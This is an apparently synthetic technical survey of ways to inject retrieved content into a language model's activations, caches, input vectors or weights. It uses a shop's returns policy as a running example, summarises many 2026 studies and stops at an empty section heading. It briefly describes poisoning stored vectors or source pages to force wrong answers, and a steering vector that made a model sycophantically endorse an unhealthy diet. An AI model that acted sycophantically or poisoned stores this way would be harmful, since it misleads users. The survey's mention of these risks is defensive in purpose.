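# Injecting retrieved content into a language model's internals: methods, failures and safeguards

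## Where retrieved content can enter a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model before it answers. This supplies facts that were missing from the model's training data or have changed since. The usual method, text retrieval, puts the documents as readable text in the prompt, the input that the model continues. A less common method, internal injection, converts the retrieved material into the kinds of numbers the model already uses in its computations and inserts them into its activations, attention cache, input vectors or weights. The document itself need not appear in the prompt.

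Suppose a shop runs an assistant on its website. The shop's current policy allows returns for 30 days, but an older policy allowed 14. The model's training data included copies of the old page, so without a retrieved source the model answers "14 days". The assistant has to find the current policy and answer "30 days". Researchers call what a model can state without a retrieved source its parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights.

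### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current assistants use the transformer architecture, which turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

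Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they stay the same whatever a customer asks. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes a particular input, so a question about returns produces different activations from a question about opening hours. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to classify the ways of changing a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning (further training) changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations.

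The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back, and the stream does no processing of its own. A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer on the stream h as:

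h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After twenty layers, the residual stream holds the original token vector plus everything those layers added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. An engineer can therefore inject content by adding an outside vector to the same sum, and every later layer computes with it.

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. An attention component, or head, multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the key at each position s up to and including t:

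score(t, s) = qₜ · kₛ / √d

where d is the length of the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at position t. If the prompt contains the sentence "Returns accepted within 30 days", a head whose query matches the key at "30" can carry that number forward to the place where the model is about to write its answer.

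A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values do not change as the text grows. The system can therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache and compute new ones only for each new token. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) classifies this cache as a transient memory that speeds up generation. Most systems eventually discard it, but some of the methods below save it.

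According to *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025), text in the prompt affects the answer only through keys and values, whereas models hold most of their factual knowledge in the MLP weights. The two return periods are therefore in different places, with the 30 in the cache and the 14 in the weights. Su and colleagues argue that this is why models make weaker and less reliable use of pasted text, particularly when it contradicts what they learned in training.

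### Text retrieval, step by step

Text retrieval has four steps, which Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, set out as an algorithm.

1. **Index.** Before any customer arrives, an embedding model converts each passage of the shop's documents into a vector, and the system stores the vectors.
2. **Search.** When a question comes in, the system converts it into a vector too, scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, and keeps the best few. Older methods such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question, and count rare words for more.
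3. **Paste.** The system joins the chosen passages to the question.
4. **Answer.** The model generates a reply from the combined text.

The customer reads "You have 30 days to return it", perhaps with a link to the policy page. An engineer who opens the log finds the policy sentence in the prompt, word for word. Sunil and colleagues count being able to trace an answer back to a document as one of the main advantages of RAG. The log also helps explain wrong answers. If the assistant answered "14 days" and the policy sentence is in the prompt, the search worked but the model failed to use the retrieved sentence. If the sentence is missing, the search or the index failed.

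### Steering

The simplest form of internal injection adds one vector to the residual stream:

h becomes h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction that changes what the model says, and α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the other way. To get v, researchers collect two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour they want and one that shows its opposite, and run both through the model. They average the activations at a chosen layer within each set and subtract. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes this as:

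v = mean(activations of target prompts) − mean(activations of source prompts)

An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so most of what the two prompts had in common cancelled out. The researchers added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In one example, a user proposed eating only dessert. Llama 2 called it a great idea when a sycophancy vector was added at layer 13 (α = 2), but declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat when the vector was subtracted (α = −2). Larger multipliers made the text worse.

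A returns policy is harder to capture in a vector than sycophancy, because it is a fact with conditions attached rather than a tendency. The shop's engineer could collect prompts that end in "30 days" and matching prompts that end in "14 days", and subtract the second set's activations from the first's. The resulting vector might well push the model towards 30, but it would poorly represent the rest of the page, such as the exception for sale items or the address for parcels. *Memory Inception* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier steering work, where the vector usually came from a few words with one precise meaning.

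### Four internal routes

The other three routes can carry whole documents. In one of them, used by *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026), the model processes a passage once, and the saved keys and values are loaded in front of later questions.

Compressed tokens are a few learned vectors that stand in for a longer document in the model's input. *AdaMem* (2026) distinguishes this "soft" compression from "hard" compression, which shortens the retrieved text but keeps it human-readable. *Memorilla* (2026) stores one vector per passage ahead of time, then makes a fixed number of compressed tokens from those vectors for each question.

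An adapter changes the model's weights. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two small matrices to a large weight matrix and can be removed afterwards. A system can train an adapter for each document in advance, or it can generate one on demand with a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs weights, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) does.

| Route | What is stored | When it is computed | Can a person read it? |
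|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | One direction for a chosen layer, with a strength α | In advance, from contrasting sets of prompts | No. The prompts behind it and its effect on outputs give clues |
| Cached states | Keys and values at every layer, for each source token or for a compressed set | Usually once, when the document enters the system | No, but the system can keep the source text beside them |
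| Compressed tokens | Vectors that take the place of words in the input, or document vectors from which to make them | In advance, or partly anew for each question | No. They need not match any word in the vocabulary |
| Adapter weights | A pair of small matrices for each adapted weight matrix | In advance by training, or on the spot by a hypernetwork | No. A person can only question the model with the adapter attached |

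The last column has the same answer in every row. According to *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people can read and check tokens directly, while a single number in an internal vector has no straightforward meaning of its own. Keeping the source text helps, but it is separate from the vector, so someone has to make sure the two still match.

### Why anyone would do this

One reason to cache passages instead of pasting them into the prompt is that the prompt stays shorter. Pustovit compared the two methods on questions that needed several searches. With Qwen3-8B, the pasted prompt reached 739 tokens per query after five searches, while the cached version stayed at 35, the length of the question alone. In a separate comparison on 700 questions and two models, cached and pasted text gave identical outputs, provided the cached text had the same formatting as the prompt.

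Loading a saved cache can also be faster than pasting in text, which the model has to process again for every question unless the system caches the prompt. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) loaded ten compressed caches in 30 to 50 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds to process the equivalent 120,000 tokens of text. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) found that on small local devices, reloading a saved cache was 11 to 136 times faster than reprocessing a conversation of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

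Saved states can also persist between sessions, so a returning customer's earlier conversation could be loaded as a cache instead of a transcript. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes this for personal assistants, but does not yet report accuracy measurements. It keeps the raw text as the official record, which the system can use if the cache expires or the model changes. *Internalizer* (2026) aims to do something similar with adapters, which a model would compute once and keep.

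Better answers are a much weaker reason to inject content internally. When Rakotonirina and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the right document for each question, pasted text averaged 73.6 points over five benchmarks, two cache methods scored 73.4 and 70.6, and LoRA adapters scored 64.5. These results weaken the argument that knowledge works better in the weights, although the test did not include documents that contradicted what the model had already learned. For a one-sentence returns policy, internal injection would save the shop almost nothing. It becomes worthwhile when the assistant needs a long manual or customer history for every question.

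### The returns policy under each route

Whichever route the shop chooses, the customer sees a similar fluent sentence with a number in it. The wording doesn't show whether the number came from the policy page or from the model's training. The routes differ in what the engineer sees.

With a steering vector, the log contains the customer's question but not the text of the policy. It also contains a layer number, a value for α and the vector itself, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. The engineer also has to check the gate, the rule that decides whether to inject a stored item for the current input. If the gate lets the returns vector through when a customer asks about delivery times, the assistant may promise delivery in 30 days.

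With cached states, the log again holds only the question and a pointer to a file. The caches that Rakotonirina and colleagues loaded took up 850 MiB for about 6,000 token positions, so an uncompressed cache of a 20-token policy sentence would need roughly 3 MiB, compared with about a hundred bytes for the text. If the shop changes its policy from 30 days to 45 and edits the web page, the file still contains the 30-day policy until someone recomputes it.

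Compressed tokens add retrieved content to the input as a few extra vectors next to the question. An engineer can see how many vectors there are but can't read what they encode. Suppose an assistant correctly states a store's 30-day return policy but omits the exception for sale items. Inspecting the vectors won't show whether the compression lost the exception or the model ignored it.

An adapter stores the new policy in weights, where the old one already was, and the engineer can check it directly only by asking the model. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reads adapters by attaching one and questioning the model with no document in the prompt. In the shop's case, the answer "30 days" would be reassuring, but "14 days" would be hard to interpret, because a useless adapter and an adapter made from the old page would both produce it.

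Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledge in their remarks on ethics that knowledge stored in weights or caches is "harder to inspect or update" than a retrieved passage. If a model using text retrieval wrongly answers "14 days", an engineer can look for the error in the prompt. Under internal injection, the same wrong answer could mean that the gate stayed shut, that the stored item was out of date, that α was too small, or that everything worked as designed and the model still answered from its parametric knowledge.

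A shop that wants to rely on such a system has three questions to settle:

- **Which source wins?** The policy gives 30 days and the model's parametric knowledge gives 14. This is a knowledge conflict, and the system needs some way to resolve it in favour of the right source.
- **Who can tamper with it?** Poisoning means planting or altering source material so that the system later gives an answer the attacker wants. An attacker might edit the policy page before the system converts it, or change the stored numbers afterwards.
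- **Who can tell afterwards?** Provenance is the record of which source, stored item or training knowledge actually caused a statement. A link to the policy page under the answer is a faithful citation only if the page supports the "30 days" and also helped cause it.

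## Storing and retrieving steering vectors

In the steering examples so far, researchers chose each vector by hand and used one at a time. A shop with thousands of customers would need many vectors, perhaps one for each thing a customer has said, and a way to find the right one. Researchers have built such stores for tasks and for the skills of AI agents, and both kinds raised the models' scores. Facts stored in the same way have mostly been useless, so this method may not suit information such as the shop's returns policy.

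### Write, key, gate and read

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, built a store for things users say about themselves, which sits beside a frozen model (one whose weights never change). Jumle calls each sentence worth remembering an "experience". For example, a user might say "I can't stand jazz music" and then ask for help discovering new music.

To write the memory, the system runs the model on the request twice, once with the jazz sentence in front and once with a reference in its place. The reference can be another sentence or nothing at all. Subtracting the reference run's activations from the other run's gives the shift:

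Δ = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ with the experience − hₜ with the reference)

The sum runs over the tokens of the request. The weights wₜ add up to one and are larger where the model's prediction of the next token was less certain.

The system files the shift under a key, a vector that describes the situation (here, someone asking about music). It computes the key from a run without the jazz sentence, because the later conversation won't contain that sentence either:

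k = normalise(averageₜ Wᵀ(hₜ − μ))

Here μ is the model's average state on 100 generic prompts. The matrix W "whitens" the states, which means that it scales down the directions in which all of them vary most. Normalising makes the key's length one. A second matrix, M, links keys to shifts, and each new pair updates it:

M becomes M + (Δ − Mk)kᵀ

If the store was empty, this leaves M = Δkᵀ, and multiplying M by k gives back Δ exactly.

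In a later conversation, the system turns the user's new text into a query q, by the same steps that produced the key. The gate opens if the best match between q and a stored key exceeds a threshold θ, and the system then adds the recalled shift at its chosen layers:

g = 1 if maxⱼ cos(q, kⱼ) > θ, otherwise 0

h becomes h + α g Mq

Jumle's keys have 256 numbers, but this example uses two. The stored key is (0.6, 0.8) and the query is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. This exceeds a threshold of 0.9, so the gate opens. Since M = Δkᵀ, Mq = 0.96Δ, and at α = 1 the system adds 0.96 times the stored shift Δ to the residual stream. A query of (1, 0) would have a cosine of only 0.6 with the key, so the system would add nothing.

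Jumle set θ separately for each item and layer, at the 95th percentile of the match scores that generic prompts produced. The system computes its gates in a first pass with no memory attached, so an injected shift can't affect its own gate. It then adds shifts at three late layers, because in preliminary tests shifting all three together had a much larger effect than shifting any one alone. The gate checks only whether an item is relevant, so a tampered vector stored under the right key would pass.

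Good keys are hard to make because a model's states for different subjects can point in almost the same direction. Jumle found that, without whitening, keys for unrelated situations were nearly as similar as keys for related ones. Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.99 between Qwen3-4B's states for "wife" and "brother". The model does distinguish the two words, but the difference between their states is small compared with what they share. Wind trained a small network to bring out this difference, which cut the average similarity between distinct words from 0.98 to 0.09. In a shop's vector store, the keys for "returns" and "delivery" could easily be just as similar, and the gate would then open for the wrong question.

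### A library of task vectors

An early store of this kind held tasks instead of personal details. It relied on task vectors, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) described in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. When a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, the model's state at the end of the prompt carries much of their information. Inserting that state while the model reads a new question can replace the examples.

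In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) collected such vectors for 20 tasks, including commonsense questions, mathematics and spotting social bias. They made ten vectors per task, each from a prompt with 16 examples, and recorded which layer worked best for each one. When a question arrives, a small trained classifier scores it against the stored prompts. If the best score is below a threshold, the system adds nothing. Otherwise, it uses the layer most common among the ten best matches and adds the retrieved vector there at double strength.

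Wang and colleagues also tried matching questions to vectors by plain similarity measures, such as the cosine. None of these scored above 0.28 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, while the trained classifier scored 0.96.

Across Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, the library raised average accuracy by 11.4 percentage points over the same models without examples. Mistral's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 43.7% with prompts of about 124 tokens. Putting 16 examples in the prompt instead scored higher, at 53.0%, but took about 2,161 tokens. The gate also limited the vectors' effect on unrelated subjects. When the library contained only mathematics vectors, Mistral's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3% and its scores in other subjects barely changed.

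The gains were less consistent in other tests. On five tasks missing from the library, Llama3-8B improved from 39.9% to 45.6% on average, but its accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 72.0% to 63.4%. When Wang and colleagues combined vectors with examples retrieved as text, Pythia improved from 22.1% to 28.3%, but Llama3 dropped from 55.8% to 53.1% and Mistral from 55.5% to 53.5%. They suggest that larger models already make good use of examples in the prompt and that the extra vector interferes.

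In all of these tests, the vector brought out an ability the model already had, and none required it to supply a fact the model had never seen.

### Steering vectors for agent skills

An agent is a model that acts in several steps, for example by searching a web shop and then buying something. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) stored agents' past experience as steering vectors. They argue that an agent can read correct written instructions and still skip a step, so acting directly on its internal states may help.

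The system builds contrasts from the agent's history. If the agent has both succeeded and failed at a task, the system compares the final states of the two attempts. If it has only failed, the system compares the useful steps within an attempt with the bad ones, which are commands that the agent repeated or the environment rejected. For a new task, a retriever finds the most similar past tasks and pools their contrasts. The system then extracts one main direction from the pool and adds it at a chosen layer for every token the agent generates.

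Zhao and colleagues tested three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and navigation (BabyAI). The table gives the average score across all four benchmarks. "Workflows" are written step-by-step instructions from past tasks. The fixed vector comes from the averaging method that Panickssery and colleagues used on Llama 2.

| Memory | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
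|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| One fixed vector for all tasks | 18.58 | 16.84 | 22.79 |
| Retrieved steering vectors | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Written workflows | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| Retrieved vectors plus workflows | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

All three models did better with vectors retrieved from similar past tasks than with no memory, and worse with the fixed vector. Written workflows still beat the retrieved vectors on average for every model, so the best case for steering is as an addition to text. On Qwen3-8B, adding retrieved vectors to workflows scored four points more than workflows alone.

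Signals for general habits, such as exploring a room, grew stronger as the system pooled more past experience. Task-specific signals, such as those for placing an object where it belongs, peaked at a moderate pool size and then weakened as contrasts from other tasks interfered. Zhao and colleagues also note that the vector stays the same throughout a task, even though an agent needs to do different things at the start and end.

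They used ordinary text retrieval for facts about users, assuming that text handles such facts well. Jumle set out to test whether steering vectors could store facts too.

### A pre-registered test of facts and preferences

The study used 41 items and two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Twelve items were facts, such as the name of the user's dog. Fifteen were leanings, such as being vegetarian or on a tight budget, and eight were dislikes. The other six picked out one option among many, such as a favourite genre or a home country. Jumle wrote each item into a separate memory, then started a new conversation that did not contain the item. The test compared replies with no memory, with the memory at four strengths from α = 0.5 to α = 3, and with the original sentence in the prompt.

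Four controls, all at α = 2, separated the effect of the content from the effect of pushing on the model at all:

- a random vector of the same size as the recalled shift, sent through the item's own gate
- the shift from a different item, sent through this item's gate
- a memory written from a neutral sentence
- the item's own memory with the gate forced open

Jumle pre-registered the study, fixing the claims, the rules for judging them and the statistical methods before running anything. Qwen3.5-9B, the larger of the two models, also graded the replies.

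The gate kept the memory from changing most replies to unrelated prompts. On 50 such prompts, 98.4% of the smaller model's replies and 98.2% of the larger model's matched the replies given without memory, token for token. With the gate forced open, only 5.7% and 10.1% matched. The failures below therefore happened in conversations where the memory was supposed to act.

**Facts.** Jumle counted a fact as cleanly used if a coherent reply treated the right value as a fact about the user, for example in a birthday message to the user's sister. At the best strength, this happened in 15% of replies from the smaller model and 12% from the larger one. With the fact in the prompt, the figures were 96% and 98%. At higher strengths, the models mentioned the fact more often, but mostly in loops. Asked for the dog's name at α = 2, the 9B model produced "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and kept repeating the name.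 At lower strengths, the models usually answered that they did not know. The random vector, the shift from a different item and the memory of a neutral sentence never produced the right value.

The models could not reason from a stored fact either. Jumle asked yes/no questions, such as whether the dog is called Pepper and whether it is called Max, and the correct answer was "Yes" for half of them. Without a memory, the models answered "No" to everything and so scored 50%. With the fact in the prompt, they scored 94%. The stored shift did not raise accuracy above 50% at any strength, and at α = 2 it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 15 points. A model would need the same kind of reasoning to apply the 30-day limit when a customer asks, "I bought this kettle 20 days ago, can I return it?"

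**Leanings.** Jumle scored each reply +1 if its recommendations fitted the user's trait, −1 if they went against it, and 0 if they did neither or the reply was incoherent. At α = 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one. Putting the original sentence in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At α = 2, the grader marked 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent, up from 14% and 3% without a memory, and the gain was no longer statistically clear. The pre-registered claim required a clear gain at both strengths, so it failed on both models.

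That verdict depends on the grader. Jumle later had all 34,200 replies graded again by other models, including three from different families. The majority vote of those three showed clear gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at α = 2. The original grader was the strictest about coherence. Under either grading, the usable range of strengths is narrow, and the effect varied widely between items. Steering worked well for "vegetarian" and "early riser" but had no effect for "celiac" and "lactose intolerant", where a bad recipe could make someone ill. The model also sometimes presented the user's trait as its own.

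**Dislikes.** When the system stores a dislike, the reference it subtracts determines whether the memory steers replies toward or away from the disliked thing. Jumle compared three references for sentences like "I can't stand jazz music". In the table, a positive number means the replies moved away from the disliked thing, as intended.

| Reference subtracted | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
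| The opposite ("I'm a huge jazz fan") | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of similar dislikes (rock, pop and so on) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 |

With the average of similar dislikes as the reference, the 9B model answered a request for cooking music with "Jazz Classics" and a list of jazz musicians. Subtracting "I can't stand rock" from "I can't stand jazz" removes the shared dislike and leaves the topic, so the vector pushes the model towards jazz. If the reference is "I'm a huge jazz fan", the subtraction removes the topic and keeps the attitude. Subtracting nothing keeps both, but the topic has the stronger effect because models represent negation weakly. For traits that users stated positively, all three references pushed the model the same way.

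The easiest store to build saves vectors without subtracting anything from them, but a model steered with those vectors would recommend seafood to people who said they hate it. Jumle reports that storing the topic separately from its sign (like or dislike) fixes the problem when the system is given the sign. Detecting the sign automatically is still unsolved.

These results come from two small models of one family, with 6 to 15 items in each group. The dislike result rests on seven items for the smaller model and eight for the larger. Every label came from a language model, and Jumle did not carry out the human check planned in the pre-registration. One of the additional graders, Llama-3.1-8B, was unreliable because 48% of the replies it marked as using a fact did not contain the fact. Jumle excluded it, and the remaining graders agreed closely about facts. The gap between 15% and 96% is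 too wide for grading errors to explain, but the size of the effect on leanings is much less certain.

### Why a fixed vector loses facts

Jumle explains these results by what happens to a sentence that stays in the prompt. Attention goes back to it at each new token and takes from it whatever the current question needs. The effect of the sentence therefore differs from one question to the next. In symbols, its effect on the model's state for a question x is

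Δ(x) = c + r(x)

where c is the same for every question and r(x) changes with the question. Storing one average keeps c and loses most of r(x).

For "I'm vegetarian", c is useful because nearly every question about food calls for the same push away from meat. A dog's name matters almost only when someone asks about the dog, so averaging leaves little except a push towards saying "Pepper". To see what a stored shift encoded, Jumle passed it through the model's output layer, which turns any internal vector into a ranking of words. At half the model's depth, "Pepper" and the other stored answers typically ranked around 70,000th in a vocabulary of about 248,000. They reached the top ten only near the end of the network, just before the model chooses a word.

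A follow-up experiment located where in its prompt a model reads a fact. Jumle ran the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and a copy with the name Rocky, then transplanted activations from the Pepper run into the Rocky run at one position at a time. Transplanting the activations at the name itself switched the answer completely, while transplanting those at the word "dog" in the question changed nothing. The model was fetching the name from the position where the user had stated it, and a vector added at other positions leaves attention with nothing to fetch. This test covered only seven facts, on Qwen3.5-2B and an older 1.5B model.

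Studies of task vectors support the same conclusion. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) used a linear formula to compute a new task vector from each question. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that an injected task vector works like a single example. They predicted that it would fail on two-way tasks, such as translating words in either direction between two languages. Models with task vectors scored close to 50% on such tasks, about the same as random guessing, although putting several examples in the prompt often worked.

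Even for a broad tendency such as truthfulness, steering works better when the direction is adjusted to the question. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores several directions for the same concept and chooses among them according to the model's current activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its combined score for truthful and informative answers was on average 9.9% higher than that of the best method using one direction for all inputs.

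Jumle presents the fixed-average account as an interpretation that fits the results. The loops might instead come from constant pushing, since the system added its shift at every token while the gate was open. Jumle also wrote facts only with nothing as the reference. The vector imagined earlier for the returns policy, which subtracts "14 days" from "30 days", has not been tested this way.

### Two systems that do recall facts

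Two other designs get facts back out of stored vectors, which at first sight contradicts the account.

Ryu, Piao and Kim (2026), in *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size*, start with a document too long for the model to read at once. The system picks out sentences that look factual and gives each a label, such as the name of the person it concerns. It then optimises one vector per sentence until the frozen model, given a fixed prompt asking it to recall the fact with that label, reproduces the sentence. The key is the model's own activation x on that recall prompt. When the activation recurs, the system compares it with the stored keys kᵢ at that layer and adds a weighted sum of the vectors rᵢ to the layer's output y:

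y becomes y + g Σᵢ aᵢ rᵢ, where aᵢ = softmax(50 cos(x, kᵢ))

The gate g opens if the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.6. The factor of 50 sharpens the softmax so much that the best match gets almost all the weight.

To answer a question, the system first searches an index for the relevant labels, then has the model regenerate each matching sentence and puts those sentences into an ordinary prompt. This fits the fixed-average account well. Each vector is only used with the recall prompt, so averaging loses nothing, and attention over readable text handles the part that depends on the user's question. Because a single vector held a whole sentence here, the result does rule out a stronger claim that one might draw from Jumle's study, that a single vector is too small to hold a fact.

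On questions about one fact in texts of 128,000 to two million tokens, the system answered 48 of 55 correctly. The results for two million tokens alone look less reliable because they rest on few questions. At that length, the system answered two of four correctly with Phi-3.5-mini, two of three with Qwen3-4B and four of five with Llama-3.1-8B. On questions that needed two facts, it answered 11 of 32 correctly. In a test with reworded questions that shared few words with the source, it answered only one of eight correctly, while ordinary text retrieval answered seven.

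An engineer can spot failures by reading the regenerated sentences, as when the label "Duchy" brought back a garbled string about Normans. When Ryu and colleagues deleted 8 of 64 stored facts, the model could no longer recall them, and its output for the other 56 did not change. But a shop that can keep the text of its returns policy has no reason to store it this way. Each fact needs its own round of optimisation, and each recalled sentence needs its own generation pass before the answer can start. For Qwen3-4B, one sentence takes up 12,288 stored numbers.

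In Wind's experiments with Qwen3-4B, replacing late-layer states with a stored fact also produced loops ("Mark Mark Mark"). A trained encoder for the stored values scored 100% on the facts in its training data but got none of eight new ones right. Wind recovered seven of those eight by inserting a single key-value pair into attention at layer 35 of 36, for the first generated token only. The value is the direction that the model's output layer associates with the answer word, scaled up to the size of the model's own states. Restricting the injection to one token stopped the loops, so continuous injection seems to be part of Jumle's problem.

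The model in Wind's system never works out the answer itself. If the user asks what Mark does for a living, small networks outside the model identify the person and the relation, look up "doctor" in a table and inject that word for the model to output. The whole pipeline correctly answered 94.4% of 54 simple cases, 19.4% of 36 hard cases and 57.6% of the full set of 132. Most of the errors came from the outside networks misidentifying the relation a sentence expressed. Each answer also has to be a single token, which would exclude most of the information in a returns policy.

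Jumle mentions one more exception, a memory of similar design that conveys facts because its developers trained the model to read from it. The failure therefore applies to frozen models, which were never trained to use an added shift.

### Strength, transfer and several matches

The right strength differs from vector to vector, even when a vector suits its content. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. For each style, they searched for the layer and strength that expressed it most strongly while keeping the text coherent. Styles that shape a whole reply, such as a formal tone or step-by-step structure, worked best. Rhyme and screenplay format, which matter only at certain points in the text, were among the worst on both models, as one would expect if a constant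 push preserves only features that stay constant throughout the text.

Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector's settings on short general questions, then used the vector for emails and summaries. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries, and a few became stronger. If a store sets α only once, when it saves the vector, the steering will therefore be too strong in some later conversations and too weak in others.

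A real customer might also match several items at once, such as being vegetarian, on a budget and shopping for children. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors by averaging them, applying them at different layers, or removing their overlap before adding them. With every method, the text expressed each style less well as the number of vectors grew, and each method needed its own tuning to keep the text coherent. Jumle's study avoided this difficulty by giving each item a separate memory, so its 98% selectivity was measured with only one item per store. A store with thousands of keys would give the gate many more chances to open by mistake.

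## Injecting documents as cached states, compressed tokens or adapter weights

A single steering vector loses facts because it pushes the model in the same direction whatever the question. Caches, compressed tokens and adapters can hold a whole document, and their effect can change with the question. A customer who asks about a kettle can get an answer based on the document's 30-day limit, and one who asks about parcels can get the address. How much of the document's information reaches the model varies widely, even between two ways of making an adapter.

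### Cached states that only some layers read

*Memory Inception* uses small caches, called banks, that only a few layers and heads can read. Each bank encodes a piece of guidance text, such as a personality description or a checklist for solving differential equations.

To build a bank, the system puts the guidance under a short heading and runs both through the frozen model. It keeps the keys and values for the guidance and discards those for the heading. Models of this type normally rotate each key according to its token's position. The system stores the keys before this rotation, so a bank has no fixed place in the conversation and an engineer can attach or remove it at any point.

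The system then chooses which heads may read the bank. It runs sample prompts and measures how much better each head's queries match the bank than they match a reference bank with the opposite content. It keeps the best heads in each layer, then the best layers, and does not change the selection afterwards. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 48 layers read the bank.

At each chosen head, attention works in two stages. The head first attends to the prompt and to each bank separately, which gives one output, u, for each. It then decides how much weight each output gets. For a bank b with M entries, whose attention scores are s₁ to s_M, it computes a number called the evidence:

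β_b = log((1/M) Σₘ exp(sₘ)) + c_b

π = softmax(β)

output = Σ_b π_b u_b

The prompt counts as one of the banks in these formulas. The term c_b is a gain that the engineer can set. Dividing by M keeps a long prompt from outweighing the other banks just because it is long. In ordinary attention, a prompt with 100 times as many tokens as the bank would start with an advantage of log 100, or about 4.6.

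Suppose the evidence is 1 for the prompt and 0 for the bank, with no gain. The softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the prompt supplies most of the head's output. A gain of 2 raises the bank's evidence to 2 and swaps the weights. The version for Qwen3 simplifies this by fixing the prompt's evidence at zero, so the bank's share depends only on its match with the query and its gain.

The researchers compared guidance stored in a bank with the same kind of guidance placed in the prompt. PHYSICS contains university-level questions in six subjects, and HARDMath covers applied mathematics. The scores are percentages for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

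| Test | No guidance | Guidance in the prompt | Guidance in a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYSICS | 73.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| HARDMath | 61.0 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| HARDMath, differential equations only | 13.0 | 20.4 | 25.9 |
| HARDMath, polynomial roots only | 19.0 | 34.9 | 23.8 |

The bank came first in 10 of 12 comparisons on PHYSICS (six subjects, with the model's thinking mode on and off), but its average lead over the prompt was only 1.5 points. Prompting was better overall on HARDMath. For one group of integrals, the model scored 73.3 with the bank and 83.3 with no guidance. Prompting also led in personality tests on a larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

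Some details of the experiments make small differences hard to trust. The sample prompts used to choose heads came from the same pool as the test questions, and the researchers did not check for overlap. For HARDMath, they did not record whether the prompt and the bank always contained the same text.

Banks looked strongest when a user asked the assistant to change its style halfway through a conversation. On Qwen3, the bank scored 0.82 for adopting the new style and the prompt 0.44, but the system swapped the bank at the moment of the change and left the original instruction in the prompt. When the researchers added the new instruction to the prompt, the prompt scored about 0.84 and the bank about 0.75, in a simple average over 18 combinations of style change and conversation length. The bank also lowered the average quality score of replies to 7.75, compared with 8.54 for prompting, and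 to 3.98 in long conversations that changed from dismissive to anxious.

All of these tests used guidance, and the researchers chose the right bank for each task in advance. They did not test retrieval, or whether a bank read by five layers can carry a fact such as the 30-day limit. The evidence that caches preserve facts comes from the full caches described earlier, which gave the same outputs as pasted text.

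### Training an adapter for each document

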